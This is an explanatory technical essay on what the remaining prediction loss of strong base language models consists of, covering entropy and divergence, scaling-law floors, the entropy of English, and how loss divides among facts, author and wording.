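# What the remaining prediction loss of strong language models consists of

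## How text prediction is scored and what strong models still lose

A language model is a program that, at each position in a text, gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A token is usually a word or part of a word. The context is the text before that position, up to the model's length limit. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts nearly all its probability on "Paris", but after "She opened the door and saw", it has to spread the probability over thousands of words, and no amount of training will narrow that spread much.

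Developers train such a model on trillions of tokens of existing text, adjusting its parameters (the numbers inside it) so that it assigns more probability to each token that comes next in the text. The result is a base model, which has not yet been tuned to chat or follow instructions. All the measurements below are of base models.

Even the strongest language models have some prediction loss on almost every token. A better model could avoid some of it. The rest comes from the text itself, because several words could come next and the preceding text doesn't determine which one does.

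### The log score and its units

The score for one token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, so a lower score is better. Base-2 logarithms give the score in bits and natural logarithms give it in nats, where one bit is about 0.693 nats. A token given probability 1 scores 0 bits, one given probability 1/2 scores 1 bit, and one given probability 1/100 scores about 6.6 bits. The model's loss, or cross-entropy, is the average score over a long text.

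The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Because the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability, the losses of the tokens add up to the loss of the passage. Arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, can use the model's probabilities to store the passage in almost exactly that many bits, so a model with a lower loss compresses text better.

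Loss per token is a treacherous number for comparing models, since vocabularies differ. A model with long tokens makes fewer and harder guesses. Researchers therefore divide by the length of the text in bytes (in English, one byte is one letter, space or punctuation mark). *Byte Language Models*, a 2026 study of models that read single bytes, has the conversion in this form, as *Byte Language Models* (2026) applies it to a mixed validation set:

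bits per byte = (number of tokens ÷ number of bytes) × (loss per token in nats ÷ 0.693)

*Parameter Golf* (2026), a study of a contest in training compact models, provides figures that illustrate how token length affects loss per token. The contest's baseline model scored 1.2244 bits per byte with a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens, which average about 2.4 bytes each. Its loss was therefore 2.94 bits, or 2.04 nats, per token. A model that compressed the text equally well with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, which average about 3.7 bytes each, would have a loss of 3.14 nats per token. That is about half again as high, only because each token covers more text.

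Some leaderboards instead report a compression rate, which is the compressed size as a percentage of the original. A byte holds 8 bits, so one percentage point equals 0.08 bits per byte by the formula in *Quantifying LLM Base Model Quality through Compression*. Scores in any of these units aren't comparable across languages because a Russian letter takes two bytes in the usual encoding and a Chinese character takes three, which lowers the figure per byte even when the model predicts the text no better.

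### Entropy plus divergence

Fix one context. Write p(w) for the true probability that token w comes next and q(w) for the model's probability. "True" needs a gloss, since somebody wrote the text only once. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, take p to be the distribution of continuations that human writers would produce. The model's expected cost is the sum of p(w) log 1/q(w) over all tokens. Since 1/q is the same as 1/p times p/q, and the logarithm of a product is a sum, the cost splits in two:

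Σ p(w) log 1/q(w) = Σ p(w) log 1/p(w) + Σ p(w) log p(w)/q(w)

The first term on the right is the entropy of the next token. It doesn't depend on the model's probabilities, so no model can reduce it. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model's distribution q from the true distribution p. Since ln x is at most x − 1, the sum of p ln(q/p) is at most the sum of q − p, which is zero because both sets of probabilities add up to one. The divergence is the negative of the first sum, so it is never negative. It is zero only when q equals p everywhere, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities.

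For example, suppose only two words can come next, the first 70% of the time and the second 30%. A model that predicts these probabilities has a loss of 0.515 bits when the first word comes and 1.737 bits when the second does. Its average loss is 0.881 bits, which is the entropy. A model that gives each word 50% has a loss of 1 bit either way, so its divergence is 0.119 bits. A model that gives the first word 90% and the second 10% correctly favors the first word, but its average loss is higher than the 50/50 model's, at 1.103 bits, of which 0.222 are divergence. This is because its loss is so high in the 30% of cases where the second word comes.

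The irreducible loss is the entropy averaged over all contexts, and the reducible loss is the divergence averaged over them. Loss is irreducible only relative to the context the predictor sees. If a detective names the murderer on page 200, the name on page 210 adds almost no loss for a predictor that sees both pages, but a lot for one that sees only the last paragraph.

A measured loss is a single number that does not show how much of it is entropy and how much is divergence. Arora and Goyal illustrate this with an old example by Terry Winograd, in which city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence". A person is certain that "they" means the councilmen, but language models of about 2016 were split roughly evenly between the two groups. Their loss was 1 bit, the same as for the 50/50 guess above, but here the entropy is zero, so the whole bit is divergence.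 Ordinary text seldom contains such questions, but the assumption is that a model that misreads "they" will also mispredict nearby words.

The text alone doesn't show how much of a model's loss is entropy and how much is reducible. A long context rarely occurs twice, so a corpus usually contains only one continuation of it, which isn't enough to estimate the probabilities of the alternatives. Arora and Goyal conclude that measuring the reducible part requires asking humans. Their conclusion is reasonable for the total reducible loss, but text alone is enough to compare two models. When both score the same text with the same context, the entropy is the same for both and cancels when their losses are subtracted, so the whole difference is reducible loss in the weaker model.

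The same method works with models of equal strength. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) used three 9.7-billion-parameter models that differ only in their random training seed. The models averaged 0.644 bits per byte on recent web text. Pooling their predictions (averaging the log probabilities and rescaling them) reduced the loss to 0.628. At least 0.016 bits per byte of the models' average loss was therefore reducible, whatever the entropy of the text. The bound is low because pooling doesn't remove errors that all three models share.

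### Why calibration is not enough

A model is calibrated when its probabilities match frequencies, so that tokens it gives a 70% probability come next 70% of the time. A calibrated model can still have reducible loss. In the two-word example, the 70/30 odds could be a blend of two equally common kinds of context, one where the first word follows 90% of the time and one where it follows 50%. A model that cannot tell them apart and always gives 70/30 is perfectly calibrated, and its average loss is 0.881 bits. A model that gives the correct odds for each kind has an average loss of 0.469 bits in the first and 1 bit in the second, or 0.734 bits overall. The first model therefore had 0.147 bits of reducible loss.

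Ravanbakhsh and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that ignores the context and always predicts each word's overall frequency. If "the" makes up 5% of all text, the model gives it a 5% probability at every position, and it appears at 5% of them. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its predictions are nearly useless. They show that, in general, a calibrated model's reducible loss equals the information about the next token that is in the context but missing from the model's prediction.

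To test how closely real models match that description, the same researchers fitted corrections that use only a model's output probabilities, not the context, and applied them to 45 public models from four families. If a model's probabilities were systematically too extreme, such a correction would reduce its loss. The corrections reduced the loss by less than 0.34%, and for the largest model tested, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, the best one reduced it by about 0.02%. A more flexible correction might reduce the loss further, so this does not rule out larger errors in the probabilities. Still, on this evidence, strong base models' loss above the entropy comes mostly from failing to use information in the context.

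"Fail to exploit" covers ignorance as well as inattention. For example, after "The capital of Burkina Faso is", a predictor can reliably give the next word only if it knows the city.

### Where open base models stood in 2026

The lowest losses that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured were on web pages from the August 2026 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They chose recent text to reduce the chance that the models had been trained on it, and gave each model up to 1,024 tokens of a page. Converted from nats to bits per byte, the losses were 0.481 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, 0.491 for Kimi-K2-Base (from the Chinese company Moonshot AI), 0.509 for GLM-4.5-Base, 0.527 for DeepSeek-V3-Base and 0.570 for Qwen2.5-72B. Qwen's loss was 0.089 bits per byte higher than DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base's, so at least that much of it, roughly a sixth, was reducible. The same method can't give a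 minimum for DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, because no model in the comparison had a lower loss.

A model with a loss of 0.481 bits per byte can compress a page of 3,000 characters to about 180 bytes. A five-letter English word and its space take 2.9 bits on average, equivalent to a choice among seven or eight equally likely words. This average combines many tokens that take almost no bits with a few that take a lot.

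The two leading models swap places in a second test from the same study. With contexts of 512 bytes, or about ninety words, Kimi-K2-Base scored 0.638 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base scored 0.682. The text was almost certainly FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages selected for educational quality, which the rest of that experiment uses. The researchers kept those pages out of the training data for their own small models, but Moonshot and DeepSeek may not have done the same. The gap of 0.2 bits between the DeepSeek model's scores on the two tests cannot be attributed to the text or the context length alone, because both changed.

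The choice of text affects the loss about as much as the choice of model. DeepSeek-V3-Base has a loss of 0.621 bits per byte on C4, a cleaned sample of the web from 2019, and 0.527 on the pages from 2026. That gap is slightly wider than the one between Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base on the 2026 pages. If memorization caused the gap, the loss would be lower on C4, since the older text had years to enter training data.

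Uncheatable Eval's *LLM Compression Leaderboard (Base Model)* breaks down the loss by kind of text for base models of up to 50 billion parameters, using material newly published on the web. In late November 2026, Google's gemma-4-31B ranked first with an average of 0.503 bits per byte. The table compares it with a small and a large model from an older family, Qwen2.5, with the leaderboard's percentages converted to bits per byte.

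| Text | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-32B | gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| C++ code | 0.414 | 0.262 | 0.247 |
| Python code | 0.588 | 0.400 | 0.379 |
| Mathematics papers | 0.702 | 0.492 | 0.505 |
| English Wikipedia | 0.836 | 0.613 | 0.554 |
| BBC news | 0.855 | 0.655 | 0.602 |
| English fan fiction | 1.003 | 0.769 | 0.730 |

The best of these models has three times as much loss per byte on fan fiction as on C++. This could mean that models have the most room to improve on fan fiction, or equally that its writers are freest and its entropy is highest. We can't tell which from the loss levels, or from the improvement within the Qwen family alone. From the small model to the large one, loss fell more on fan fiction in absolute terms (0.23 bits, against 0.15 for C++) but more on C++ in relative terms (37%, against 23% for fan fiction).

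The leading closed models are missing from both comparisons. Scoring a given text requires the probability of each of its tokens, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) states that such tests are impossible through companies' APIs. The paper compares only DeepSeek's own base models, on internal documentation, company code and academic material. The newer V4.1-Flash-Base had the lowest loss on every set, with about a third of the backbone parameters of V4-Pro-Base. But on SimpleQA-Verified, a quiz of short factual questions, it answered 42.3% correctly, against 55.2% for V4-Pro-Base.

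This evidence comes from one developer's private text, and knowing trivia may help less in predicting technical material of this kind than in predicting an encyclopedia. Still, it shows that one model can predict some texts better than another while recalling fewer facts. The best open models still lose half a bit per byte on fresh web pages. How much of that loss could any predictor remove, and would removing it take more facts, a better grasp of who is writing, or neither?

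## The floor in scaling-law fits and the entropy of English

Researchers usually extrapolate to estimate how much of a model's loss is reducible. They train many small models, fit a formula to how the loss falls as model size and training data grow, and use it to predict the loss with unlimited amounts of both. This predicted loss isn't necessarily the entropy of the text, because it depends heavily on the formula and on the models used in the fit. The entropy of English also varies with how much context the predictor has.

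### How a fit produces a floor

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), whose *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* introduced DeepMind's model Chinchilla:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the training data grow. E is the loss that remains when both terms have vanished. Hoffmann and colleagues interpreted E as the entropy of natural text.

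Researchers estimate E from a fit rather than measuring it directly. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They then used an optimizer to find the values of the five constants (E, A, a, B and b) that best fit the models' losses. E is the part of the loss that remains after subtracting the fitted terms for limited model size and limited data.

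Estimating the floor requires a long extrapolation because the exponents are small. With an exponent of 0.34, halving the size term takes 7.7 times as many parameters, and cutting it by 90% takes about 870 times as many. Over the range of model sizes that anyone can afford to train, it is hard to tell a high floor that the loss approaches quickly from a low floor that it approaches slowly.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, whose pooled models gave a minimum for the reducible loss in the previous section, also ran a test that shows how weakly the data constrain the floor. They fitted this formula to results from their own small byte-level models, covering 78 combinations of model size and training budget. They fitted it with the floor fixed at 0.593 bits per byte, with it fixed at 0.638, and with the optimizer free to choose it. Each time, they also left out one model size and predicted its losses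 from the others, with typical errors of 0.029, 0.030 and 0.030 bits per byte respectively. Moving the floor by 0.045 bits per byte barely changed the errors because the other constants adjusted to compensate.

### A worked example with two fits

Hoffmann and colleagues published the constants E = 1.69 nats per token, A = 406.4, a = 0.34, B = 410.7 and b = 0.28. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) recovered the losses of individual models from a figure in the original paper and found that these constants fit them poorly. Fitting the same formula to the recovered losses gave E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658, so the floor, E, is higher and the data term falls faster.

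Both fits are now history, but they show what a floor implies for a large model. Take one with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, roughly the scale of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B from 2024. The formula gives these values in nats per token:

| | Original fit (2022) | Refit (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Floor E | 1.690 | 1.817 |
| Size term | 0.046 | 0.044 |
| Data term | 0.084 | 0.032 |
| Predicted loss | 1.820 | 1.893 |
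| Reducible loss | 0.130 | 0.076 |
| Reducible share | 7% | 4% |

In both fits, the floor is well over nine tenths of the loss. But the two floors differ by 0.127 nats, about as much as the reducible loss in the first column, even though both come from the same experiments. Rounding also matters, because an exponent printed as 0.28 could be anything from 0.275 to 0.285, and the data term falls from 0.098 to 0.072 over that range.

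The example also extrapolates far beyond the experiments, to 25 times the parameters of the largest model in the original study and 30 times its largest training set. It does not measure the loss of Llama or any other model of that size. The constants apply to one mixture of web pages, books, news and code, split into tokens in one way. A larger vocabulary makes tokens longer and raises the loss per token on the same text, and a different mixture has a different entropy.

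The two floors would be 0.51 and 0.55 bits per byte even if each token covered 4.8 characters, which is generous for a tokenizer of that time. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base has a lower loss than both, 0.481 bits per byte, on web pages from 2026. Because the text is different, this doesn't prove the floors wrong, but it does mean that neither can serve as a floor for text in general.

### Floors that larger models have already passed

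A better estimate for current models would use the same text for all of them and a unit that does not depend on the tokenizer. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues did this with their web pages from August 2026. They fitted a single floor to 28 groups of models from five families, ranging from 70 million to about 15 billion parameters, since the text was the same for all of them. They fitted separate constants for how fast each family's loss falls. Their formula has one term for the loss that pooling several models removes, another for the reducible loss that remains after pooling, and no separate term for data.

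The best-fitting floor was 0.317 nats per byte, or 0.458 bits. To test how tightly the data constrain it, the researchers varied the floor, refitted the loss that remains after pooling, and kept every floor whose squared error was at most 26% above the minimum. These floors ranged from 0.260 to 0.352 nats. They then lowered the upper end to 0.334, the loss that DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base achieved, because the entropy can't exceed a loss that a model has achieved. They treat this as a sensitivity range rather than a confidence interval because the statistical assumptions behind the 26% cutoff hold only approximately.

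The floor lies between 0.375 and 0.481 bits per byte. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, the best estimate of the reducible loss is 0.024 bits per byte, or 5% of its total loss, but it could be anywhere from 0 to 0.106 bits, or 22%. The model can compress a page of 3,000 characters to about 180 bytes. A perfect predictor would save another 9 bytes by the best estimate, with a range of 0 to 40. For Qwen2.5-72B, the best estimate is that 20% of the loss is reducible, with a range of 16% to 34%.

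In the part of the range that the researchers cut off, a floor of 0.35 nats per byte was statistically consistent with the results from models of up to 15 billion parameters, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base and Kimi-K2-Base had already scored below it on the same pages. The fit to C4, the older web sample, had the same problem. Its best floor was 0.385 nats per byte and its range extended to 0.425, yet GLM-4.5-Base had scored 0.417. An earlier C4 floor, which the researchers still used for one comparison, was 0.437, and both GLM-4.5-Base and DeepSeek-V3-Base have lower losses than that. These models may have seen some C4 pages during training, which would lower their losses without being evidence about the entropy of unseen text. This is less likely for the pages from 2026, though they can contain older quotations and boilerplate.

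Small changes to the floor have large effects on extrapolations to bigger models. The same researchers calculated how big Pythia models (an older open family) would have to be before two of them, pooled, predicted text better than one model with twice the parameters. Across the range of floors, the answer ran from 2.9 trillion to 1.6 quadrillion parameters, a factor of about 550.

### A floor near zero for code

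Hoffmann's formula has a constant in it, so a fit will nearly always find some floor. Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, compared it with a formula that can do without one. They trained 117 models on computer code, with 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters and 2 to 128 billion training tokens, and measured their losses on a private codebase. Fitted to these losses, Hoffmann's formula became

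L(N, D) = 0.2193 + 534.374/N^0.4853 + 76.0743/D^0.2983

The other formula, the Farseer law, has nine constants instead of five, and in it the benefit of extra data depends on the size of the model. Its first term depends on size alone:

exp(−0.0047 × N^0.239 − 0.8188)

As N grows, the number in the brackets falls without limit and the term goes to zero. The second term, which depends on both size and data, ends up at 0.0000008. The Farseer fit therefore has practically no floor, while Hoffmann's formula has a floor of 0.219. Luo and colleagues don't name the unit of their losses, so this floor can't be compared with those for English, but the two code fits can be compared with each other.

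Farseer and Hoffmann's formula both fit the 117 models well, with average errors of 0.82% and 1.03%. Farseer's slightly better fit means little, because it has more constants to adjust. Luo and colleagues also trained three models with more computation than any in the fit, which provide better evidence. Hoffmann's formula predicted losses that were 1.7% to 3.5% too high for all three, while Farseer's predictions were off by 0.1% to 1.0%, some too high and some too low.

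One of the three had 2.27 billion parameters, 341 billion training tokens and a measured loss of 0.254. About 14% of that loss is reducible if the floor is 0.219, but practically all of it is if Farseer is right. Yet Hoffmann's formula was only 3.4% off in predicting this model's loss, so a formula can predict the next model's loss quite well while being badly wrong about how much of it is reducible.

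The predictions diverge at much larger scales. For a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, Hoffmann's formula predicts a loss of 0.23 on code and Farseer predicts 0.11. Neither prediction is very reliable, because both extrapolate about a hundred times beyond the data in both model size and training tokens.

Luo and colleagues also give a reason to expect a floor near zero. A context of 4,095 tokens almost never occurs twice in a finite corpus, so within the corpus the next token is certain. That is true of the corpus, but it doesn't describe the people who wrote it. A model that had memorized the whole corpus would have no loss on it but would still have to guess on new code, and the losses in this study were measured on new code. Luo and colleagues allow that an idealized source of endless text may have a positive entropy, and their argument is no evidence against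 this.

### Does the entropy of English level off?

Claude Shannon estimated the entropy of English in 1951 by showing a person a stretch of text, having them guess the next letter until they got it right, and recording the number of guesses. An identical twin who made the same guesses in the same order could rebuild the text from these numbers, so the numbers carry all the information in the letters. From how often the person needed one guess, two guesses, and so on, Shannon calculated upper and lower bounds on the entropy. With 100 letters of context, the bounds were about 1.3 and 0.6 bits per letter.

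Researchers have disagreed ever since about what happens with more context. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026) recount in *Large language models and the entropy of English* that Shannon thought the entropy per letter leveled off at around 100 letters of context. Wolfgang Hilberg later argued that the same data fit a steady decline proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of letters of context. Under Hilberg's rule, English would have no floor, because quadrupling the context would always halve the entropy per letter. The total information in a text would still grow, but only with the square root of its length.

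Shannon's data could not settle this, but language models can predict text from thousands of letters of context. Scheibner and colleagues tested OLMo 2 1B, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen3 8B and a 1.7-billion-parameter model they trained themselves. They gave the models long documents from C4 and averaged the loss at each position, up to 4,096 tokens for the three public models. The loss kept falling as the context grew to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of leveling off. But it fell much more slowly than the early part of the curve would suggest, so Hilberg's square-root relation doesn't hold over this range.

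On English Wikipedia the loss also fell slowly, but on poems from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books, it was much higher and seemed to reach a plateau. The poetry test stopped at 2,048 tokens, half as far as the others, and used about a tenth as many passages as the C4 test in the same comparison, so it could have missed a slow decline further out. Scheibner and colleagues add that the difference between genres may come from the models' training data and not from the texts.

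With more context, a growing share of tokens became almost perfectly predictable, while the rest slowly became a little easier to predict. Each change accounted for about half of the fall in the model's average uncertainty.

The loss can fall with longer context even if the entropy doesn't, because the loss is the entropy plus the divergence and a longer context can reduce either. Suppose a page about Burkina Faso names the capital in its first paragraph. A model that couldn't have predicted the name before can predict it from the second paragraph on, so its loss falls, while a model that could already predict it gains nothing. Some of the decline over thousands of characters may therefore come from small models getting information from the context that a larger model would already have. Some may also come from position in the document. The C4 passages start near the beginning of a document,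 so more context always means a later position, and later parts of web pages may be easier to predict than their openings.

Without using a language model, Scheibner and colleagues counted how often each pair of characters occurs at a given distance in C4 and Wikipedia. If distant characters were independent, the frequency of a pair would be the product of the two characters' frequencies, but it differs from that product even when the characters are thousands of characters apart. In C4, the information that one character gives about another falls very slowly with distance d, roughly as d^−0.12. In Wikipedia it is smaller and drops faster beyond about 1,000 characters. These correlations are tiny, and they don't show that distant text still helps once a predictor has the nearby text. For example, a page in capital letters would produce them, but a predictor could detect the capitals just as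 well from any recent line.

The decline could also come from a hidden property that holds throughout a text, such as its subject, which a predictor identifies more precisely as it reads. The loss would then level off once the predictor had identified the property. Scheibner and colleagues point out that C4 shows no plateau, so any plateau would have to lie below half a bit per character. That is no longer a strong objection, because the best open models already have a loss of about half a bit on fresh web pages, with at most 1,024 tokens of context.

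### A toy language with a floor

The modern form of Hilberg's idea leaves room for a floor. Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, writes the entropy of a text of t tokens as

h × t + (a term that grows as t^β), with β between 0 and 1

Here h is the entropy rate, the entropy per token that remains with unlimited context. The second term is the extra information in a text of limited length, and its share per token shrinks as the text gets longer. Hilberg originally estimated β as 0.5, from contexts of up to 100 letters. Later estimates, from running a compression algorithm on very large corpora, are about 0.8 and vary little between languages.

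The entropy of the next token exceeds h by an amount that falls as t^(β−1). Doubling the context removes 29% of this excess if β = 0.5, but only 13% if β = 0.8. The later estimate therefore implies a slow decline like the one on C4, whether or not h is zero.

Dębowski illustrates the law with a toy language called the Santa Fe process. It is built on an endless list of yes-or-no questions whose answers were fixed in advance by coin flips. Each token names one question and gives its answer. Some questions come up often and others very rarely, as words do. The first time a question comes up, its answer adds one bit to the predictor's loss. After that, the answer adds nothing, provided the predictor has stored it. Which question comes next is always unpredictable.

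The floor of this language is the entropy of the choice of question. All of the loss above it comes from facts that haven't yet appeared in the predictor's training data, and some rare facts will always be missing. Earlier researchers derived scaling laws for this process, which give an exponent of 0.2 for training data when β = 0.8. Kaplan and colleagues measured about 0.095 in 2020, and the two Chinchilla fits give 0.28 and 0.37. The toy language's exponent is roughly the right size but doesn't closely match the measured values. The toy language also shows that a loss can keep falling for a very long time and still have a high floor. In real text, a reader can often work out an answer from other facts, which is impossible in the toy language because its answers are coin flips.

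### How context length could set the scaling exponents

If the entropy depends on context, more training data may help a model partly by letting it use more context. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a formula with no adjustable constants. The formula uses two measurements of a corpus. As n grows, the gap between the entropy of the next token given the previous n tokens and its limit shrinks as n^−γ, and the strongest correlation between tokens n positions apart falls as n^−β (this β is unrelated to Dębowski's).

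A corpus of P tokens shows correlations only down to a noise level of about 1/√P, so a model can't learn from weaker ones. Since the correlations fall as n^−β, the ones it can learn reach back about P^(1/(2β)) tokens. If the model makes good use of everything within that distance, its loss is about the entropy for a context of that length. This gives

loss − H∞ ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

where H∞ is the entropy with unlimited context. The assumption that the model makes good use of what it can reach is the weak step, and Cagnetta and colleagues expect it to fail for simpler kinds of models.

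They tested the formula by training transformers, the type of network behind the language models in this section, on TinyStories, a set of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The predicted exponents matched the measured ones well over the range they tested. γ was 0.325 for TinyStories and 0.265 for WikiText, so doubling the context removes about 20% of the entropy above its limit for TinyStories and about 17% for WikiText.

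These corpora are small, one of them is machine-written, and the test covers only the case where data are scarce and the model is large enough. The result still matters for interpreting E. A model with a window of T tokens can use at most T tokens of context, so even with unlimited training data its loss would level off at the entropy for that window, which is above H∞. The E in a scaling law is therefore at best the entropy for one context length. Training the same models with a window ten times as long should give a lower floor.

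The experiments don't determine H∞ either. To compare losses across context lengths, Cagnetta and colleagues rescaled them as if the entropy were proportional to n^−γ, which assumes that H∞ is zero. The rescaled curves roughly coincided, so a limit of zero described the losses well enough over the contexts they tested, but this doesn't mean that the entropy of English goes to zero.

### Is E the entropy or the limit of one kind of model?

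In 2023 Matthew Barnett, who later co-wrote the refit of Hoffmann's law, proposed forecasting powerful AI from scaling laws by estimating how much computation a model would need before its writing passed for human over long documents. His method treats the loss above E as the divergence of the model's text from human text. For a judge who knows both the true probabilities and the model's, each token of human text provides, on average, that many nats of evidence that a human wrote it.

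Starting from even odds, the judge needs 4.6 nats of evidence (the natural logarithm of 100) to reach odds of 100 to 1. For the model with 400 billion parameters, that takes about 35 tokens of text with the original Chinchilla fit and 61 with the refit. As models improve, the judge needs longer passages.

One objection in the discussion under the proposal was that E may be only the loss at which one architecture, trained in one way, would stop improving, rather than the entropy of text. If so, the model's divergence from human text is larger than its loss above E, and the judge's task is easier. For example, if a better kind of model could remove 0.1 nats from the refit's floor of 1.817, the 400-billion-parameter model's divergence would be 0.176 nats instead of 0.076, and the judge would need 26 tokens instead of 61.

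The floor in a scaling-law fit can be higher than the entropy of the text. A large enough network can represent any set of next-token probabilities for contexts of limited length, which suggests that only the entropy should remain with unlimited size and data. But this shows only that the right parameters exist, not that training finds them. For example, in a corpus made of long stretches of the digits of π, enough preceding digits determine the next one, so the entropy is close to zero. A network that only picks up statistical patterns would assign all ten digits equal probability, however many it was trained on, and a scaling law fitted to such networks would have a floor of 2.3 nats per digit.

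Ordinary text contains milder cases, such as the result of a long calculation or the next line of a proof. The context determines them, but a model can predict them only if it can do the calculation or reasoning. Otherwise, it can't distinguish them from a writer's free choice of words, and a fit counts the resulting loss as part of the floor. The objection is therefore right in principle, but how much of E comes from such cases is unknown.

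Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted a shared floor to five families of models, but this doesn't answer the objection, because they assumed that the floor was shared and all five families are transformers. E also isn't necessarily too high, since an error in the formula can put it below the entropy, as may well have happened with Farseer.

If a new model scores below a floor on the same text with the same context, the floor was too high. Measured losses can't reveal a floor that is too low, because models that stay above it may just not be good enough yet. Establishing a lower bound on the entropy takes other evidence, such as how differently several people continue the same passage.

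Even an exact floor would show only how much a model could improve on average. If DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base has 0.024 bits per byte left to gain, that is about 0.11 bits for a token of typical length. The floor would be the same whether the model loses 0.11 bits on every token because its predictions of style are slightly off, or 11 bits on one token in a hundred because it hasn't learned a fact.

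## How to divide the loss among facts, author and wording

One way to attribute loss to a cause is to imagine giving the predictor a piece of information it lacks, such as the date of an event or the habits of the writer. The resulting drop in its average loss is the share that comes from lacking that information.

### Shares as savings

Write Y for the next token, C for the context, W for the facts about the world and A for the author, meaning the writer's identity, style, beliefs and habits of error. H(Y|C) is the entropy of the next token for a predictor that has only the context. With the facts as well, the entropy is H(Y|C,W), which is never higher on average. The difference between the two is the mutual information I(Y;W|C), the average number of bits that learning the facts saves. Learning about the author after that saves a further I(Y;A|C,W), and H(Y|C,W,A) is left:

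H(Y|C) = I(Y;W|C) + I(Y;A|C,W) + H(Y|C,W,A)

This is always true, because each saving is a difference between two entropies and the one in the middle cancels.

The remainder includes uncertainty about what the author will say as well as how they will word it. After "She opened the door and saw", a predictor that knew every fact about the world and the novelist's habits would still have to guess what the character sees. Conditioning on the intended meaning M splits the remainder into I(Y;M|C,W,A), which comes from the choice of what to say, and H(Y|C,W,A,M), which is the wording entropy.

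All these amounts depend on what goes into W and A. If A included only the author's age and nationality, her pet phrases would count as wording. If A were her complete state of mind as she typed, it would include the word she was about to write, and none of the loss would count as wording. So saying that the author accounts for a tenth of the loss means little without specifying what the predictor would learn about the author.

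### A bridge with two opening years

Suppose a text gives the year a bridge opened, and the context leaves two equally likely candidates, 1931 and 1932. Ninety percent of authors write the true year, and the rest write the other. A predictor with only the context gives each year a probability of 50%, so its loss is 1 bit.

A predictor given the true year can assign it 90% probability, which reduces the average loss by 0.531 bits, to 0.469. If the predictor is also given whether this author is one of the 90% who state the true year or the 10% who don't, it can predict the text exactly, which removes the remaining 0.469 bits.

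Now suppose we give the predictor the author's type first. An accurate author will write the true year and an inaccurate one the false year, but the predictor has no information about which year is true. The odds are still 50/50, so the author's type doesn't reduce the loss. Revealing the true year next then reduces it by the full bit.

| Bits saved by | Year first | Author's type first |
|---|---|---|
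| The true year | 0.531 | 1 |
| The author's type | 0.469 | 0 |

Knowing the date removes 53% of the loss for a predictor that can't tell accurate authors from inaccurate ones, and all of it for a predictor that can. When authors make mistakes, the share of the loss due to facts therefore depends on whether the facts or the author are counted first.

The effect of the order depends on how often authors err. With an error rate of 1%, learning the year first would save 0.919 bits, so the share assigned to facts would be between 92% and 100%. With an error rate of 50%, neither the year nor the author's type would save anything alone, but together they would still save the full bit.

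Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, set out a general way to describe such cases. The 0.469 bits are synergy, information that two sources provide only in combination. Two sources can also provide the same information, which is called redundancy. Suppose that only locals review the restaurants in Leeds and Chicago, and that both cities are equally likely. Either the restaurant's location or the reviewer's nationality is enough to predict whether the next word is "flavour" or "flavor". Whichever the predictor learns first reduces the loss by one bit, and learning the other reduces it no further.

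The formula puts facts before the author, so it assigns redundancy to facts and synergy to the author. Reversing the order swaps these assignments. An older measure, co-information, gives only redundancy minus synergy, and *Redundancy and synergy in dual decompositions of mutual information gain* (2016) explains that both can be present at once. A co-information of zero could therefore mean that the order hardly matters for any token, or that large effects in opposite directions cancel out.

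Synergy also means that the value of an author model depends on how much the predictor knows about the world. Spotting a careless author lowers the loss by 0.469 bits if the predictor knows when the bridge opened, and by nothing if it doesn't. As a model improves, each kind of knowledge can make the other more valuable, so a share of the loss measured on a weak model may not hold for a strong one.

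### What a predictor could have learned

The division by cause is separate from the division into reducible and irreducible loss. Suppose a model has a loss of 1 bit on the year the bridge opened, and 0.531 bits of that loss come from not knowing the true year. If other texts in its training data contain the year, a better model could have learned it, so the 0.531 bits are reducible. If no other text mentions the bridge, they are irreducible.

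For this division to work, the ideal predictor must have learned everything that could be learned from its training text, and nothing more. It has learned the capital of Burkina Faso, which many texts record, but not the score of yesterday's match if nobody has reported it yet, even though the score is an equally definite fact and the match report's author knows it.

Author traits and wording habits divide in the same way:

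| Cause | Reducible | Irreducible |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | The capital of Burkina Faso, for a model that hasn't learned it | Yesterday's score, before anyone has reported it |
| Author | British spelling, after a page full of it | The nationality of a writer who has given no sign of it |
| Wording | How often people write "big" and how often "large" | Which of the two this writer picks this time |

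The formula above covers only the irreducible column, because H(Y|C) is the ideal predictor's loss. For a calibrated model, the same formula works with the model's prediction Q in place of the context C. Subtracting the ideal predictor's terms from the model's gives a reducible amount for each cause. These three amounts add up to the reducible loss, by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' result for calibrated models.

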